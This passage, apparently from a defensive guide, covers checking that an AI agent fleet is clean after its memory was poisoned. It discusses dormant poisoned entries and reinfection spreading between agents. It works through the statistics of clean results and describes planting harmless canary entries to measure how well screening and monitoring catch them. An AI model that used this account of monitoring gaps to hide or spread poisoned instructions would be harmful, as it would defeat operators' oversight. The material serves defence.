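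### Why a clean result can mislead

The weakest assumption is that all tasks carry the same risk, which isn't true of a dormant entry. Suppose the surviving entry concerns refunds, and one task in 1,000 is a refund. The 6,000 tasks from three clean days would include about six refunds. For numbers this small, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n, and it gives an upper limit of 39% on the share of refunds that would cause a reinfection. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 clean refunds, or about 150 days.

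Tasks in the first few days are also unlikely to be typical. If the operator reconnects the safest agents first, the early results come from agents that never read outside mail. Staff may hold back difficult or sensitive jobs until they trust the system again, and an entry about the year-end accounts won't match any task in March. The operator should start a new count each time a group of agents reconnects and keep a separate count for each important kind of task.

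Reinfections also tend to come in clusters, because one infected agent can infect others. A long quiet period may be the gap between two clusters, like the pause in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

The operator can run the retrieval software without a model instead of waiting for every kind of task to arise. They could give it every request in the logs, along with invented requests for rare jobs, and record which entries it would load. Nothing can become infected, because no model reads the results. Any entry the software never loads is effectively dormant, and people can review those entries by hand. Reviewing 1,000 of them at half a minute each would take about eight hours.

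### Planted entries and continued logging

A clean result is more convincing if the operator knows that the test would have caught a surviving infection. The operator can check this by planting harmless entries that resemble poisoned ones. No one seems to have published a trial of this in agent memory after a cleanup, but the arithmetic is the same as for clean tasks.

To test how well the usual screening finds poisoned entries, the operator can first add 60 false but harmless rules, in varied wording, to an isolated copy of the store and screen it. If the screening finds all 60, its miss rate for entries of that kind is at most 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. A safe full replay would require a miss rate of at most one in 780, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 2,340 planted entries, with none missed. The result also depends on how closely the planted rules resemble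 the attacker's, so a test that uses only obvious attacks reveals little about how well the screening finds subtle ones.

Planted entries can also test the monitoring of the live fleet. One might contain an instruction to add a meaningless code, such as "QX-4471", to internal notes on refunds. When an agent writes the code, the monitoring should raise an alarm. If the operator plants 50 such entries on different subjects and agents have loaded only 20 after three days, the test has probably reached about two fifths of the places where a similar poisoned entry could be.

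Planted entries should never ask agents to copy them, and the operator should keep the list of entries where no agent can read it. The memory software may still copy a code into its summaries, so the operator has to search for every copy when the test is over. Random codes make this search fairly easy.

The operator should keep logging after the fleet passes the test. The records that make a selective replay possible also let the operator trace a reinfection that appears months later. What each session sent outside the company is worth logging too. A simple program can check all outgoing mail for the attacker's address, and the operator has little reason ever to turn it off.

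If log entries suddenly stop, the logging may simply have failed. The Conficker sinkholes sometimes went down for hours, and once for several weeks, which looked like a sharp fall in infections. Asghari and colleagues discarded the most irregular tenth of their weekly figures to correct for this. An operator can check the logging more directly by planting a new test entry from time to time and making sure it sets off the alarm.

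At some point, more elaborate monitoring is no longer worth the effort. Jisc, which runs the network used by British universities, switched off its own Conficker monitoring while it was still producing a handful of alerts a day (Jisc, 2014). It judged that the threat was low and few systems were still vulnerable, and it continued to pass on reports from outside groups such as Shadowserver. That was reasonable for a worm that defenders had already cut off from its makers. A poisoned entry can remain dangerous without its author, so an operator should be slower to stop monitoring. The operator should continue detailed logging for at least as long as it keeps any snapshot, laptop or paused session from before the cleanup, since any of these could bring the entry back.
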